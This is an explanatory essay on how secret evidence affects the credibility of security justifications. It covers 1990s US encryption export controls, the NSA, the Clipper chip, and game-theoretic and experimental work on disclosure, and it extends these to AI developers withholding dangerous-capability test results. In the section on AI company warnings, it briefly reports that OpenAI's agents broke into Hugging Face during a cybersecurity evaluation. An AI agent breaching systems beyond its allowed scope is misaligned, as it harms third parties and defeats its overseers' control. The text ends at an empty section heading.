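# Secret evidence and the credibility of security justifications for technology controls

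## What secret evidence is and why it is withheld

Governments and companies sometimes restrict a technology on security grounds but withhold the evidence. They say that the restriction prevents serious harm, and that explaining the harm in full would itself do damage. The people bound by the restriction must then decide how much to trust a reason they cannot examine.

A clear example is from November 1996, when US President Bill Clinton (1996) determined in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* that exporting American encryption products, which scramble messages so that only the intended reader can read them, could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were on sale. An exporter could argue that a control is pointless if buyers can get the same thing elsewhere, and US law normally required officials to consider that argument when they controlled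 goods with both civilian and military uses. Clinton exempted encryption from this requirement on the ground that neither the public nor the courts could examine the facts about foreign availability without exposing classified information. Officials could still consider foreign availability, but they could not be compelled to.

Secret evidence means facts that an authority cites to justify a decision but withholds, wholly or partly, from the people the decision binds. The authority may be a state that classifies the facts or a company that keeps them private. A technology control is any rule or voluntary restriction on making, releasing, exporting, publishing or using a technology, including a government's export licence and a firm's choice to hold back a product.

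Withholding the evidence can affect the credibility of a security claim and the legitimacy and political survival of the control it supports, and one of these can be present without the others. Credibility is how likely a listener thinks the claim is to be true. A control is legitimate in the normative sense if those bound by it have good reason to accept it as rightful, and in the descriptive sense if they do accept it. It survives politically if it stays in law and in force after opponents, courts and new governments have challenged it.

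A software maker might fully accept that exporting ciphers is dangerous and still object to a refusal it cannot contest. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee study of US policy, found that firms accept a regulator's judgements more readily when they think it acts in the interest of everyone it regulates, and tend to see the same judgements as arbitrary when they don't. A control can also last for some time with little support. *Keys to the Code*, a July 1997 article in Government Executive magazine, reported that almost nobody outside government was happy with the encryption policy then in force. The policy's main terms stood for more than a year afterwards.

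### The NSA and the encryption export controls

Much of the secret evidence in the encryption dispute belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which a presidential memorandum created in 1952. The agency conducts signals intelligence, which means collecting foreign communications and breaking any ciphers used in them, and it protects American government communications from the same treatment. The NSA (2019) has described itself as the home of the country's codemakers and codebreakers. According to the National Research Council, the agency largely controlled American cryptography policy until the 1970s.

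The NSA's two jobs came into conflict once private firms sold good ciphers, because a product that protects an American bank can hide a foreign army's plans equally well. The agency stood to lose intelligence if strong ciphers spread, and as an adviser on export licences it also told the rest of the government how much that loss mattered. Government Executive reported that some critics suspected the NSA and the FBI of wanting secure communications for the government and less secure ones for everybody else. That suspicion explains why many people would not take the agency's claims on trust, though it does not make those claims false.

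US export controls classed cryptography with arms on the Munitions List, and until 1983 a firm needed an individual State Department licence for every export of a cryptographic product. According to the National Research Council, the government wanted to delay the spread of strong cryptography abroad and to monitor and influence what American firms were developing. Officials then loosened the rules in stages. From 1992, mass-market software with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce Department's less strict controls. (A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys.) At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved all commercial encryption to Commerce, but it tied the easier terms to "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that law enforcement can obtain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption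 Export Controls*, firms could export 56-bit products without this feature only if they agreed to develop it within two years. The administration dropped that condition in 1998, while Congress fought over bills to loosen the controls further. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* allowed firms to export products of any key length to companies and individuals, in most cases after a technical review. Firms still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and the restrictions on seven states, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

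### What AI developers test for

Developers of artificial intelligence now hold secret evidence of their own. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer may run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can materially help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A bad result can lead the developer to hold the model back or limit who may use it. The evidence for that restriction is the test record, which may contain the harmful answers. California regulates what developers must publish about such tests under an act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, companies must document how they have tested their models for dangerous capabilities, and the largest must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments along with the results. The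 law firm ZwillGen explains that companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that state officials must consider the same risks before sharing developers' reports of critical safety incidents with legislators.

### Reasons for withholding

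Some evidence is withheld because its content is dangerous. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. One of its examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A laboratory that published the sequence to prove how dangerous the pathogen was could help others make it. Because the term covers only true information, anyone who withholds evidence on this ground is already asserting that the evidence is sound, which may be what the listener doubts.

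Evidence can also expose a source or a method. The historian David Kahn's *Cryptology Goes Public* (1979) cites a treason trial of 1723 in which Britain's House of Lords ruled that, for public safety, the government's "Decypherers" could not be asked any question that might expose their art. The reasoning has changed little since. A country that learns how a rival solved its cipher can strengthen the cipher. But a defendant who cannot question the codebreaker will have difficulty showing that the codebreaker made a mistake.

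Evidence may also be withheld because it would reveal what its holder can or cannot do, which even a single sentence can give away. During the Second World War, the Allies read a large part of the German military traffic enciphered on the Enigma machine. One German specialist repeatedly assured Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, that the Allies were not solving the naval version. Learning that they were, even without learning how, would have given Dönitz reason to change the system. The Allies kept their success secret from the public for nearly 30 years after the war. Evidence of weakness is just as sensitive, because an agency that admits it cannot read a particular cipher gives all its targets a reason to use that cipher.

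Commercial secrecy is another reason to withhold evidence, and it has less to do with public danger. American firms seeking export approval discussed their designs with the NSA before applying, and the agency offered to sign non-disclosure agreements to protect their intellectual property. Some of what the government knew about a product was therefore the company's secret, and officials had reason to keep it confidential whether or not it affected national security.

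Governments also withhold evidence to avoid embarrassment. Admitting to reading other countries' messages damages relations with them, and Kahn counts this among the practical reasons for silence about codebreaking. In 1929 Secretary of State Henry Stimson thought the practice so incompatible with mutual trust that he ordered the closure of the bureau that did it, though as Secretary of War a decade later he was glad to read intercepted Japanese messages. An authority may also want to hide a mistake or a weak case. The National Research Council's committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit on easily exported software, found none, and concluded that the figure was most likely a political compromise.

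Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these reasons applies. Under the munitions rules, officials did not always tell applicants why they had refused a licence, and in some cases the law forbade them to because the reasons were highly classified. Many firms assumed that the NSA was responsible for every refusal, but they were sometimes wrong. The committee heard of an American bank that wanted to send encryption to its branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm. In other cases the State Department refused a licence that the NSA was willing to grant, and the NSA still got the blame. An AI developer's redactions raise a similar problem. Even if readers know that a company has cited public safety, they cannot check whether that reason applies to the missing passage. Someone honestly withholding dangerous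 evidence is therefore hard to distinguish from someone hiding a weak case, because both would give the same justification.

### What an explanation would give away

In 1996, an NSA official could have used public figures to partly explain why software with 56-bit keys needed strict control when software with 40-bit keys did not. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single graphics computer costing $83,000. Trying every key would have taken the machine about 15 days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, so a full search at the same rate would take roughly 2,700 years.

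Anyone could do that calculation, but outsiders did not know how much faster the NSA's machines were, or whether its mathematicians had found shortcuts that made trying every key unnecessary. William Crowell, the agency's deputy director, said in 1997 that breaking a 56-bit key would take 27 years, a figure that assumed 250 workstations. It supported his case without disclosing anything about the agency. A true figure for the NSA would have been much better evidence, but every foreign government could also have used it to judge whether 56-bit products were safe.

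To justify the control fully, the government would have had to explain, for example, that the NSA could read traffic protected by ciphers A and B but not C, and would lose valuable intelligence if C spread. A foreign target who heard this would switch to C. The government therefore had the most reason to hide the evidence that best supported the control. In *The Encryption Debate*, a report written for Congress, Richard Best (1998) accepted that the need for signals intelligence "cannot, for security reasons, be fully analyzed in public discourse."

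The same problem probably explains Clinton's wording about foreign availability. Officials would undercut the control if they conceded that a foreign cipher was as good as the American one, but to argue that it was worse, they might have to reveal a flaw that the NSA was using. Some flaws were not secret, however, and the National Research Council's committee found several in foreign products just by reading sales brochures and manuals. One British program, for example, accepted keys a single character long. Officials could have discussed such flaws openly, which suggests that the order prevented more debate than secrecy required.

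Even an export licence could seem to reveal what the NSA could break. Many observers outside government argued that the agency must be able to defeat any encryption it allowed out of the country. The committee pointed out that, if this argument were taken to its conclusion, the government and industry could never agree on an acceptable level of encryption for export.

Dangerous AI findings usually have a different structure, which Bostrom's distinction between data hazards and idea hazards helps to explain. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as a blueprint, while an idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be risky even without the detail. If testers find that a model can produce a working plan for disabling a type of industrial equipment, publishing the transcript would give every reader the plan. If the developer publishes only that the model succeeded, and how often, readers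 learn that a method exists and that a machine can find it. Publishing only the result is usually much safer, and the public still learns something about why the developer restricted the model.

Disclosing even the general idea of a dangerous technology can help others build it. Bostrom observes that showing something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it, and that a suitably prepared developer may need only the general idea. He also describes an attention hazard, in which a warning that singles out the most potent of an attacker's countless options shortens the attacker's search, even if every fact in the warning was already public. Concealing an idea can also reveal something about it, because an adversary who notices the concealment, or hears a developer say that a result is too dangerous to describe, may infer that the idea is valuable.

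An AI developer can often reveal that a danger exists without revealing the method, but a codebreaking agency's most valuable secret may be that it has the ability at all. If an agency reveals that it can read a cipher, its targets change the cipher and the government loses intelligence, whereas a workable attack plan released by a developer could harm anyone and cannot be recalled. Revealing a new way of breaking a cipher in everyday use would create both problems, because the details could help other attackers and the bare fact could show whose messages the finder can read. This is partly why the unpublished findings behind an NSA warning of December 2026 are so awkward to explain.

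## What listeners infer from a claim they cannot check

A listener who cannot see the evidence for a technology control can still ask how often officials would make the same claim if the threat did not exist. With an estimate of that, the listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new information, to calculate how much the claim should change their belief that the threat is real. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of any real agency's honesty.

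Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a threat is real. The listener expects officials to claim secret proof 90% of the time if the threat is real and 50% of the time if it is not, since officials can be mistaken or can want the control for another reason. In 1,000 such situations, the threat is real in 300, and officials claim proof in 270 of those. They also claim proof in 350 of the other 700. The threat is therefore real in 270 of the 620 situations where officials claim proof, so hearing the claim should raise the listener's estimate from 30% to about 44%.

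Belief rises only because officials are more likely to make the claim when the threat is real (90%) than when it is not (50%). If they were equally likely to make it either way, belief would stay at 30%, however confident they sounded. If they would make it only 10% of the time without a real threat, belief would reach 79%. Much of the argument over whether to trust a security agency is about how often it would claim secret proof when there was no real threat.

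Officials can make false claims at a high rate without anyone lying. According to an article in Columbia Gorge News on how people misread declassified files, intelligence agencies collect widely and keep material of every grade of reliability, including reports they later contradicted or discounted. The files therefore almost certainly contain something that appears to support nearly any serious allegation, so an official looking for proof can find a real document that seems to confirm a false claim.

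Now suppose an outside reviewer sees the secret file and either confirms the claim or refuses to. The reviewer confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which is 243 of the 270 true claims and 70 of the 350 false ones. A confirmation therefore raises belief in the claim from 44% to about 78%, and a refusal lowers it to about 9%. The table repeats the calculation for officials of different reliability, with a starting belief of 30% in each case.

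| How often officials claim proof when there is no threat | Belief after the claim | Belief if the reviewer confirms | Belief if the reviewer does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 95% | 33% |
| 50% | 44% | 78% | 9% |
| 90% | 30% | 66% | 5% |

The reviewer helps most when the officials' own claim is least informative. If officials would claim proof 90% of the time regardless of the truth, the listener learns nothing from the claim alone, but a confirmation more than doubles the listener's belief. This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the officials'. If both rely on the same misread intercept, the reviewer might confirm 60% of false claims instead of 20%, and belief in the middle row would reach only 54%.

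Starting beliefs matter as much as trust. Suppose two people agree that officials claim proof 90% of the time when a threat is real and 50% of the time when it is not. If one thought the threat was 5% likely to be real before hearing the claim, and the other thought it was 70% likely, their estimates would rise to 9% and 81%. They would probably still disagree about the control, even though they trust the claim equally.

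### Cheap talk

Nothing so far explains why officials would claim proof more often when a threat is real, since making the claim is just as easy when it isn't. Economists call such a message cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of laboratory experiments, describes games in which some players know something that bears on other players' decisions and can send them messages. The messages have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, so they matter only if they change what the listener does.

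Much of the research on this question builds on *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models a speaker who knows the facts and a listener whose response to the speaker's report affects them both. The paper shows that when the two want somewhat different things, the speaker in equilibrium never reports the exact truth. The speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

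Suppose, for example, that the severity of a threat lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that only officials know it. The public chooses how strict a control to accept and wants the strictness to match the severity, while officials want it 0.1 stricter. If the public took exact figures at face value, officials would add 0.1 to each, and the public would learn to subtract it. A cruder report can still be credible. If officials call threats below 0.3 "minor" and threats above 0.3 "serious", the public responds with a strictness of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. An official who sees a severity of exactly 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Officials who see a lower severity therefore prefer to say "minor" and those who see a higher one prefer to say "serious", so neither group has a reason to misreport.

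The number of grades officials can credibly use depends on how far their preferences differ from the public's. With a bias of 0.05, they can use three. Once the bias reaches 0.25, they cannot credibly use even two, and the public learns nothing from what they say. A listener who knows that an agency leans towards control should therefore give some weight to whether it calls a threat serious, but very little to whether it calls the threat serious or extremely serious.

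According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can convey the whole truth to a listener who wants the same thing, but conveys no information if one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a simple case like this one, a speaker who wants the strictest possible control regardless of the facts also conveys no information, because that speaker would always use whichever phrase reliably raised the public's estimate.

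Officials may refrain from saying whatever suits them because they dislike lying or fear what a legislature will do if it catches them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes a continuum from speakers who can lie freely to speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. In the first example, the difference between 90% and 50% represents the effect of these deterrents. Secrecy weakens them, because an official who expects the file to stay closed for decades has less reason to fear being found out.

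### Why silence should count against the speaker

At the other end of Kartik's continuum, information is verifiable. A speaker can disclose a document or withhold it, but cannot forge it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a speaker gains nothing by staying silent under these conditions.

Suppose severity again runs from 0 to 1, but the speaker now wants the listener to think the threat as severe as possible, and the speaker's gain equals the listener's estimate. If the listener at first treats silence as a sign of an average threat, 0.5, every speaker whose evidence shows a severity above 0.5 does better by disclosing it. Only speakers below 0.5 then stay silent, so the listener lowers the estimate for silence to 0.25. Speakers between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by disclosing too, so the estimate falls to 0.125, and so on until only a speaker with nothing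 to show has no reason to disclose. A sensible listener therefore reads silence as the worst news for the speaker's case, which for someone who wants a technology control means that the threat is trivial.

Many people who have never studied economics reason that if officials had proof, they would show it. That inference is sound if showing the evidence has no downside and the listener knows the speaker has some. Both assumptions can fail when the evidence is secret.

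Robert Verrecchia removed the first assumption in 1983, in a model of company managers for whom disclosure is costly, for instance because rivals learn from it. If disclosure in the illustration carries a fixed penalty of 0.2, a speaker who discloses a threat of severity 0.4 ends up with 0.2. If all speakers below 0.4 stay silent, the listener estimates their average severity at 0.2 as well, so the speaker at 0.4 does equally well either way. Only speakers above 0.4 disclose. Silence still counts against the speaker, but the listener now takes it to mean a severity of 0.2 instead of zero. A real threat of severity 0.35 goes unproved, because disclosing it would leave the speaker with 0.15, less than the 0.2 from staying silent.

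In the cases where governments and developers most want to withhold evidence, the harm from disclosure tends to grow with the threat. This version does not fit those cases, because it implies that the public would see evidence for all the grave threats and miss only the lesser ones. An agency loses more by proving that it can read an important adversary's communications than a minor one's, and publishing a recipe for a pathogen does more damage if the pathogen is worse.

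Suppose instead that a speaker who discloses loses a fixed share of the threat's severity. If the share is 40%, a speaker with the gravest possible threat keeps 0.6 after disclosing, which beats the 0.5 that the listener would assign to an average silent speaker. Every speaker with a threat above about 0.83 therefore discloses. The listener's estimate for silence then drops, which leads speakers with lesser threats to disclose, and this continues until every case is disclosed, as before. If the share is 60%, even the speaker with the gravest threat would keep only 0.4 and does better by staying silent. Nobody discloses, and the listener assigns 0.5 to every threat, whether its severity is 0.95 or 0.05. Speakers disclose every case when the share is below one half and none when it is above.

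The second result needs a qualification. A listener who treated every silence as proof of a trivial threat could in principle force disclosure even at a share of 60%, because a speaker would then gain nothing by staying silent. But this blanket suspicion of secret claims forces disclosure only while no one deviates. Once speakers with threats below 0.1 stay silent, silence is worth 0.05 to them. Speakers with threats up to 0.125 then do better by joining them, followed by those up to about 0.16, and so on until everyone is silent.

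In 1985 Ronald Dye removed the other assumption, that the listener knows the speaker has evidence. In his model, a speaker who has none cannot prove it. Suppose half of all speakers have evidence and half have none, and disclosure is free again. Speakers whose evidence points to a severity above about 0.41 show it, and those whose evidence points to a lower severity keep quiet. The listener cannot distinguish the quiet speakers who have evidence from those who have none, so the best estimate for all of them is 0.41. The public often knows even less than the listener in this model. When an official says that a classified file supports a control, outsiders may not know how much evidence the file contains, or whether it bears on the question at all.

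Both obstacles were present when the United States published intelligence about Russia's plans before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. President Joe Biden told reporters that his government had shared declassified evidence so that there could be no confusion. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* disputes that description. The government did sometimes release raw material on troop movements, such as satellite pictures. But American and British officials gave no supporting evidence for Moscow's alleged plans to stage a pretext for war, citing the need to protect sources and methods. The disclosure models would predict roughly this difference. A satellite picture of a tank park reveals little that an adversary does not already assume, but proof of a secret plan may identify the person who passed it on. The public therefore had to take the more surprising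 claims on trust.

### Costly signals

A speaker who cannot show the evidence for a claim can sometimes support it by taking an action that someone who did not believe the claim would lose too much by taking. Such an action is called a costly signal.

Suppose a software company says its new product is too dangerous to sell and gives up $100 million in profit by withholding it. If the company believes the product is dangerous, it may expect a release to cost it $300 million in lawsuits and lost customers, so withholding is cheaper. If it does not believe this, withholding brings only publicity, worth perhaps $40 million, and the company loses $60 million overall. Only a company that believed its own warning would withhold the product, so an outsider can infer the belief without seeing any test results.

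The inference fails if the attention is worth $150 million, because a company with no worries would then also hold the product back. It also fails if the product was not ready or would have lost money, because then the company has given up nothing. A dispute in April 2026 raised this kind of doubt. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis" just after the company unveiled a model so powerful that it let only a few selected partners use it. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing". In the terms of the example, Altman was claiming that the attention was worth more than the sales. His remark is also cheap talk from an interested party, since OpenAI competes for the same customers. To judge between them,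 an outsider would need to know how much revenue Anthropic lost by restricting access and how much the publicity brought in.

Government controls are usually weaker signals of a real threat than they look, because someone else pays for them. American software firms bore most of the cost of the encryption export rules through lost sales, while the NSA would have borne little of it whether or not its fears were justified. An agency sends a stronger signal when it spends its own money, for example by replacing a cipher across its own networks before telling others to do the same. Giving up a secret may be the strongest signal, because an agency that sacrifices a working source to prove one claim loses everything the source would have supplied later. It is unlikely to do that for a threat it considers minor.

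Even a very expensive signal shows only that the speaker believes the claim. It rules out a bluff but not a mistake, because an agency that has misread an intercept will replace its ciphers just as readily as one that has read it correctly.

### How people respond to secret information

In these models, listeners count secrecy against the speaker unless they see a good reason for it. Real people often do the opposite, at least when they can read the secret information. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2013) ran three experiments on how Americans judge foreign-policy information. They found that people use secrecy as a sign of quality, a heuristic (rule of thumb) that saves the effort of a full judgement.

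In the first experiment, 97 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, acted as State Department advisers. According to a press account of the research, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), they recommended whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians, after receiving one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. Some participants learned that the unfavourable fact had been classified and the favourable one was widely available, while others learned the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the unfavourable fact was secret and 3.01 when the favourable fact was, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range.

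The second experiment gave 56 students at the University of Colorado two real policy papers from 1995 about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, which advises the president, and they took different sides. Each student read both papers and was told that one of them, chosen at random, had been secret. Students who believed that the Council's paper had been secret gave it 8 out of 11 for quality, against 6.89 from those who believed it had always been public. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports a smaller difference for the same experiment, 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public. If those are averages over both papers, and about half the students saw each arrangement, then the State Department's paper would have scored about 6.9 when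 described as secret and 7.0 when described as public. The effect of secrecy may therefore depend on which agency wrote the paper.

In their third experiment, Travers and colleagues used a 1978 Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes their report that participants who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate. These participants also thought the Council's resulting decisions were wiser. This last finding bears most directly on technology controls, because it suggests that secrecy can improve people's opinion of a decision as well as of the information behind it.

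The participants may not have made a mistake, though the word "heuristic" implies that they did. In a comment on Richey's article, Dick Heuer objected that calling the preference a bias requires showing that secret reports are less likely to be correct than public ones. Kristan Wheaton replied that participants rated identical information more highly when they thought it was secret, so the label alone raised their ratings. These points are compatible. If secret papers are better on average, a reader with no other way to judge a paper about Belarusian aircraft is right to give some weight to the label, but will still misjudge a paper that officials classified for a poor reason.

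Several readers of Schneier's post suggested instead that people rate public documents lower because they expect governments to write them as public relations. Officials have less reason to flatter themselves in a memo meant for colleagues. The experiments cannot rule this out, because all three compared material presented as secret only with material presented as public. Lower ratings for public documents would therefore produce the same results as higher ratings for secret ones.

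The distinction matters for a claim of secret evidence. In all three experiments the participants could read the secret, whether it was the unfavourable fact about the politician or the once-classified memo. The public in a dispute over a technology control usually has only an official's statement that such a memo exists, and that statement is public and written to persuade. If people trust formerly secret papers because they seem candid, that trust should not extend to the official's statement. Travers and colleagues went further, suggesting that the secrecy of the NSA's collection of telephone records might itself lead people to assume the records were valuable, and so help to explain a poll in which most Americans found the programme acceptable. Their experiments lend this idea some support but did not test it.

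Later survey experiments more closely match the public's actual situation. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examines "quasi-secrecy", in which a government reveals part of a secret, often through unnamed officials. It argues, from two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, that such hints can raise support for military force because people infer that the operation is likely to succeed. Here, listeners generally fill in the missing information in the government's favour.

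How acceptable people find secrecy depends partly on the reason for it. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) randomly varied the reason a government gave for negotiating in secret. Respondents disliked secrecy in general. They found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. This gives a government that wants to avoid criticism an incentive to say it is protecting sensitive information. Once outsiders realise this, the stated reason loses credibility too.

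A listener may also consider who is vouching for a claim. Governments that blame a foreign state for a cyberattack rarely publish the full technical evidence, so their accusations closely resemble security justifications based on secret evidence. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2022) used two survey experiments to test how endorsements from parties, intelligence agencies and independent non-governmental bodies affect Americans' confidence in an accusation. They found evidence that Americans were polarised, especially over the threat from Russia in cyberspace. By the logic of the Bayesian example, an endorsement should count for more if it comes from someone with no stake in the accusation, who is less likely than an interested agency to confirm a false claim. But people whose initial beliefs differ widely can accept the same endorsement and still disagree about who was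 responsible.

### Warnings from AI companies

Most Americans now say they worry about the dangers AI companies describe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) cited a Politico poll from the same month as evidence that most Americans believe AI leaders when they say the technology could destroy humanity.

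Such polls cannot show how much of the worry the warnings caused. A respondent may be worried because of a chief executive's prediction, a film, or work lost to a chatbot. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the most common fear in every state was job loss (64%), followed by people becoming mentally dependent on AI (56%). People can watch for these harms in their own lives, but a company that restricts a model because of what happened in a private test asks them to believe in something much further from their experience. Many of the 86% who want independent standards share the companies' fears, so people can believe a warning and still not want the company to be the judge of it.

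Message tests by the consultancy Engagious (2026) give a better idea of what makes such a warning plausible. In August 2026 it tested arguments for AI regulation in focus groups and dial tests, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen. The consultants had planned to start with people's everyday worries about AI and then move on to catastrophic risks, but they found that audiences needed a real example of harm before catastrophe seemed plausible. In the second round, they told participants that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and many were horrified.

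The result fits the arithmetic above. A documented incident raises the listener's starting belief, so the listener is more convinced after each later claim than they would otherwise have been. But this was a test of persuasion for clients and did not try to isolate a cause. The second round also introduced a line admitting that AI risk can sound like science fiction or Hollywood, and Engagious suspects that this line prompted the many mentions of *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Either change, or both, could have made audiences more receptive.

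### Experts and repeated claims

Nearly all the evidence on how people respond to secrecy comes from lay people who read a short text once, about a subject they had no reason to care about. A commenter on Schneier's post who had seen the full paper by Travers and colleagues noted that the researchers deliberately chose obscure topics so that participants would not already have opinions. That is good experimental practice, but it left participants with little besides the secrecy label to influence their judgment. A software exporter in 1996, by contrast, had held opinions about the NSA for years and had money at stake.

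Experts could be either less or more swayed by secrecy than these readers. They can test parts of a claim against what they know. A cryptographer who heard the NSA's 27-year estimate for a 56-bit key could work out how the answer changed with more computers. Intelligence analysts commonly use the Admiralty Code, which grades a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information. That should make a secrecy stamp less persuasive. But people who handle secrets every day may be more attached to them. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's post claimed that writers in intelligence agencies routinely add a small, unnecessary piece of highly classified material to make a document more persuasive, and that this works even on readers who know the trick. This is only an anecdote, but an experiment on serving analysts could test for the effect.

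Repetition changes the problem more than expertise does, because a listener who hears many claims can learn about the speaker. In the earlier example, the threat had a 30% chance of being real. Suppose the listener does not know whether the agency making the claim is careful or inflating. A careful agency claims secret proof 90% of the time when a threat is real and 10% of the time when it is not, while an inflating agency claims it 90% of the time in either case. If the listener considers the two kinds of agency equally likely, the average chance of a claim when the threat is not real is 50%, and a single claim raises the listener's belief in the threat to 44%, as before.

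Suppose one claim then turns out to be false. An inflating agency is nine times as likely as a careful one to have made it, so the listener's confidence that the agency is careful drops from 50% to 10%. The agency's word loses almost all its value as evidence, and its next claim raises the listener's belief in a new threat only from 30% to 32%.

In this example, an agency does not regain credibility when its claim turns out to be true. Both kinds of agency say they have proof 90% of the time when a threat is real, so a correct warning does not help the listener tell them apart. The agency gains credibility only when it could have warned of a threat that later proved unreal, and did not. Starting again from even odds, one such occasion would raise the listener's confidence in the agency to 90%, and the agency's next claim would raise belief in the threat to 68%. But the public rarely notices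 when an agency decides not to give a warning, and officials who keep their assessments secret cannot easily point to such a decision.

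## Classified briefings and the fight over encryption exports

When agencies cannot make their case in public, they can present secret material to legislators in a closed, classified briefing. A committee of the US House of Representatives held one on 26 June 1997, while it was considering a bill to free most encryption exports. The House Committee on International Relations' *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), a report on the bill, lists the speakers as Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI; William Crowell of the NSA; and William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department. All three served an administration that opposed the bill. At an open hearing seven weeks earlier, the witnesses had included four people from technology companies and one from a civil liberties group, as well as officials.

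Members of Congress have access to classified information because of the office they hold, without the security clearance their staff need. House members swear an oath not to disclose classified information except as House rules allow, and a federal statute makes it a crime to reveal classified facts about codebreaking. The Constitution shields members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but the House can still discipline them. In practice, members can tell voters that a briefing took place and what they concluded from it, but not what it contained.

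In a September 1997 statement printed in the House Committee on National Security's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1997* (1997), Patrick Kennedy, a Democrat from Rhode Island, wrote that after a classified NSA briefing he believed the bill would cancel out many of the security investments his committee had made. He said that much of the intelligence the country collected was unencrypted, and that adversaries would start encrypting it if strong products became easy to get. The NSA's director had said nearly the same thing in public. Readers could dispute those reasons, but they could not know whether the briefing had contained anything more.

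Opponents of a control cannot answer secret evidence because they are not in the room and nobody may repeat it to them. For example, officials might tell a committee that they learned of a terrorist plot by listening to a cell's calls on an ordinary telephone, and would have missed it if American telephones had come with encryption. An engineer from a software company might reply that the cell used a foreign telephone, or that a free program from abroad would have hidden the calls just as well. A legislator may not know enough to raise either point, and cannot ask the engineer without revealing the secret. The officials may be right, but nobody with a reason to look for weaknesses in their argument has had the chance to do so.

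Officials can also allude to secret evidence in an open session. In July 1999 John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, testified about the 11-week air campaign that NATO had just finished against Yugoslavia. According to the House Committee on Armed Services' *U.S. Encryption Policy* (1999), he said that American forces had suffered because they could not get at their opponent's communications, and that he could not discuss this at that hearing. Critics of export controls would have wanted to know whether encryption had caused the problem and whether any American export rule could have prevented it.

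### The Clipper chip and the Cantwell bill

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed putting an encryption device called the Clipper chip into new government telephone equipment. The chip scrambled calls, but two government agencies would each hold part of its key, so investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen. The chip's cipher was classified, so outsiders, apart from a small panel of invited experts, had to take its strength on trust.

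The administration adopted the design in 1994 as a federal standard for sensitive but unclassified calls and hoped that private firms would choose it too, but they refused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, industry particularly disliked that government agencies would hold the keys. Publishing the cipher would not have met that objection, because a buyer who feared government eavesdropping had reason to avoid the chip however good its cipher was. In July 1994 the administration instead offered to let trusted private parties hold the keys, and in 1996 it renamed the idea "key recovery" and tied it to export licences. Critics called these plans Clipper II and Clipper III. The government declassified two of the chip's algorithms in July 1998, too late to show whether an open design would have sold better.

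Maria Cantwell, a Democratic representative from Washington state, proposed a bill to move all mass-market software with encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's less strict export controls. The software industry strongly supported it. The National Research Council explained that security officials wanted to keep the munitions law because it let them judge each export on national security grounds and classify the specific reasons for a decision. The bill therefore threatened both the control and the secrecy of the government's reasons, although some of its supporters accepted that security officials would still have a large say in licensing.

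The House Foreign Affairs Committee included Cantwell's proposal in a wider export bill. In June 1994 the House Intelligence Committee, which routinely works with secret material, replaced her proposal with a study. Vice President Al Gore wrote to Cantwell the following month, promising research on the market and talks with industry, and she stopped trying to restore the measure. The Commerce Department and the NSA, the agency that most opposed the change, wrote the study of the international software market and released it in January 1996.

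### Five committees and the SAFE bill

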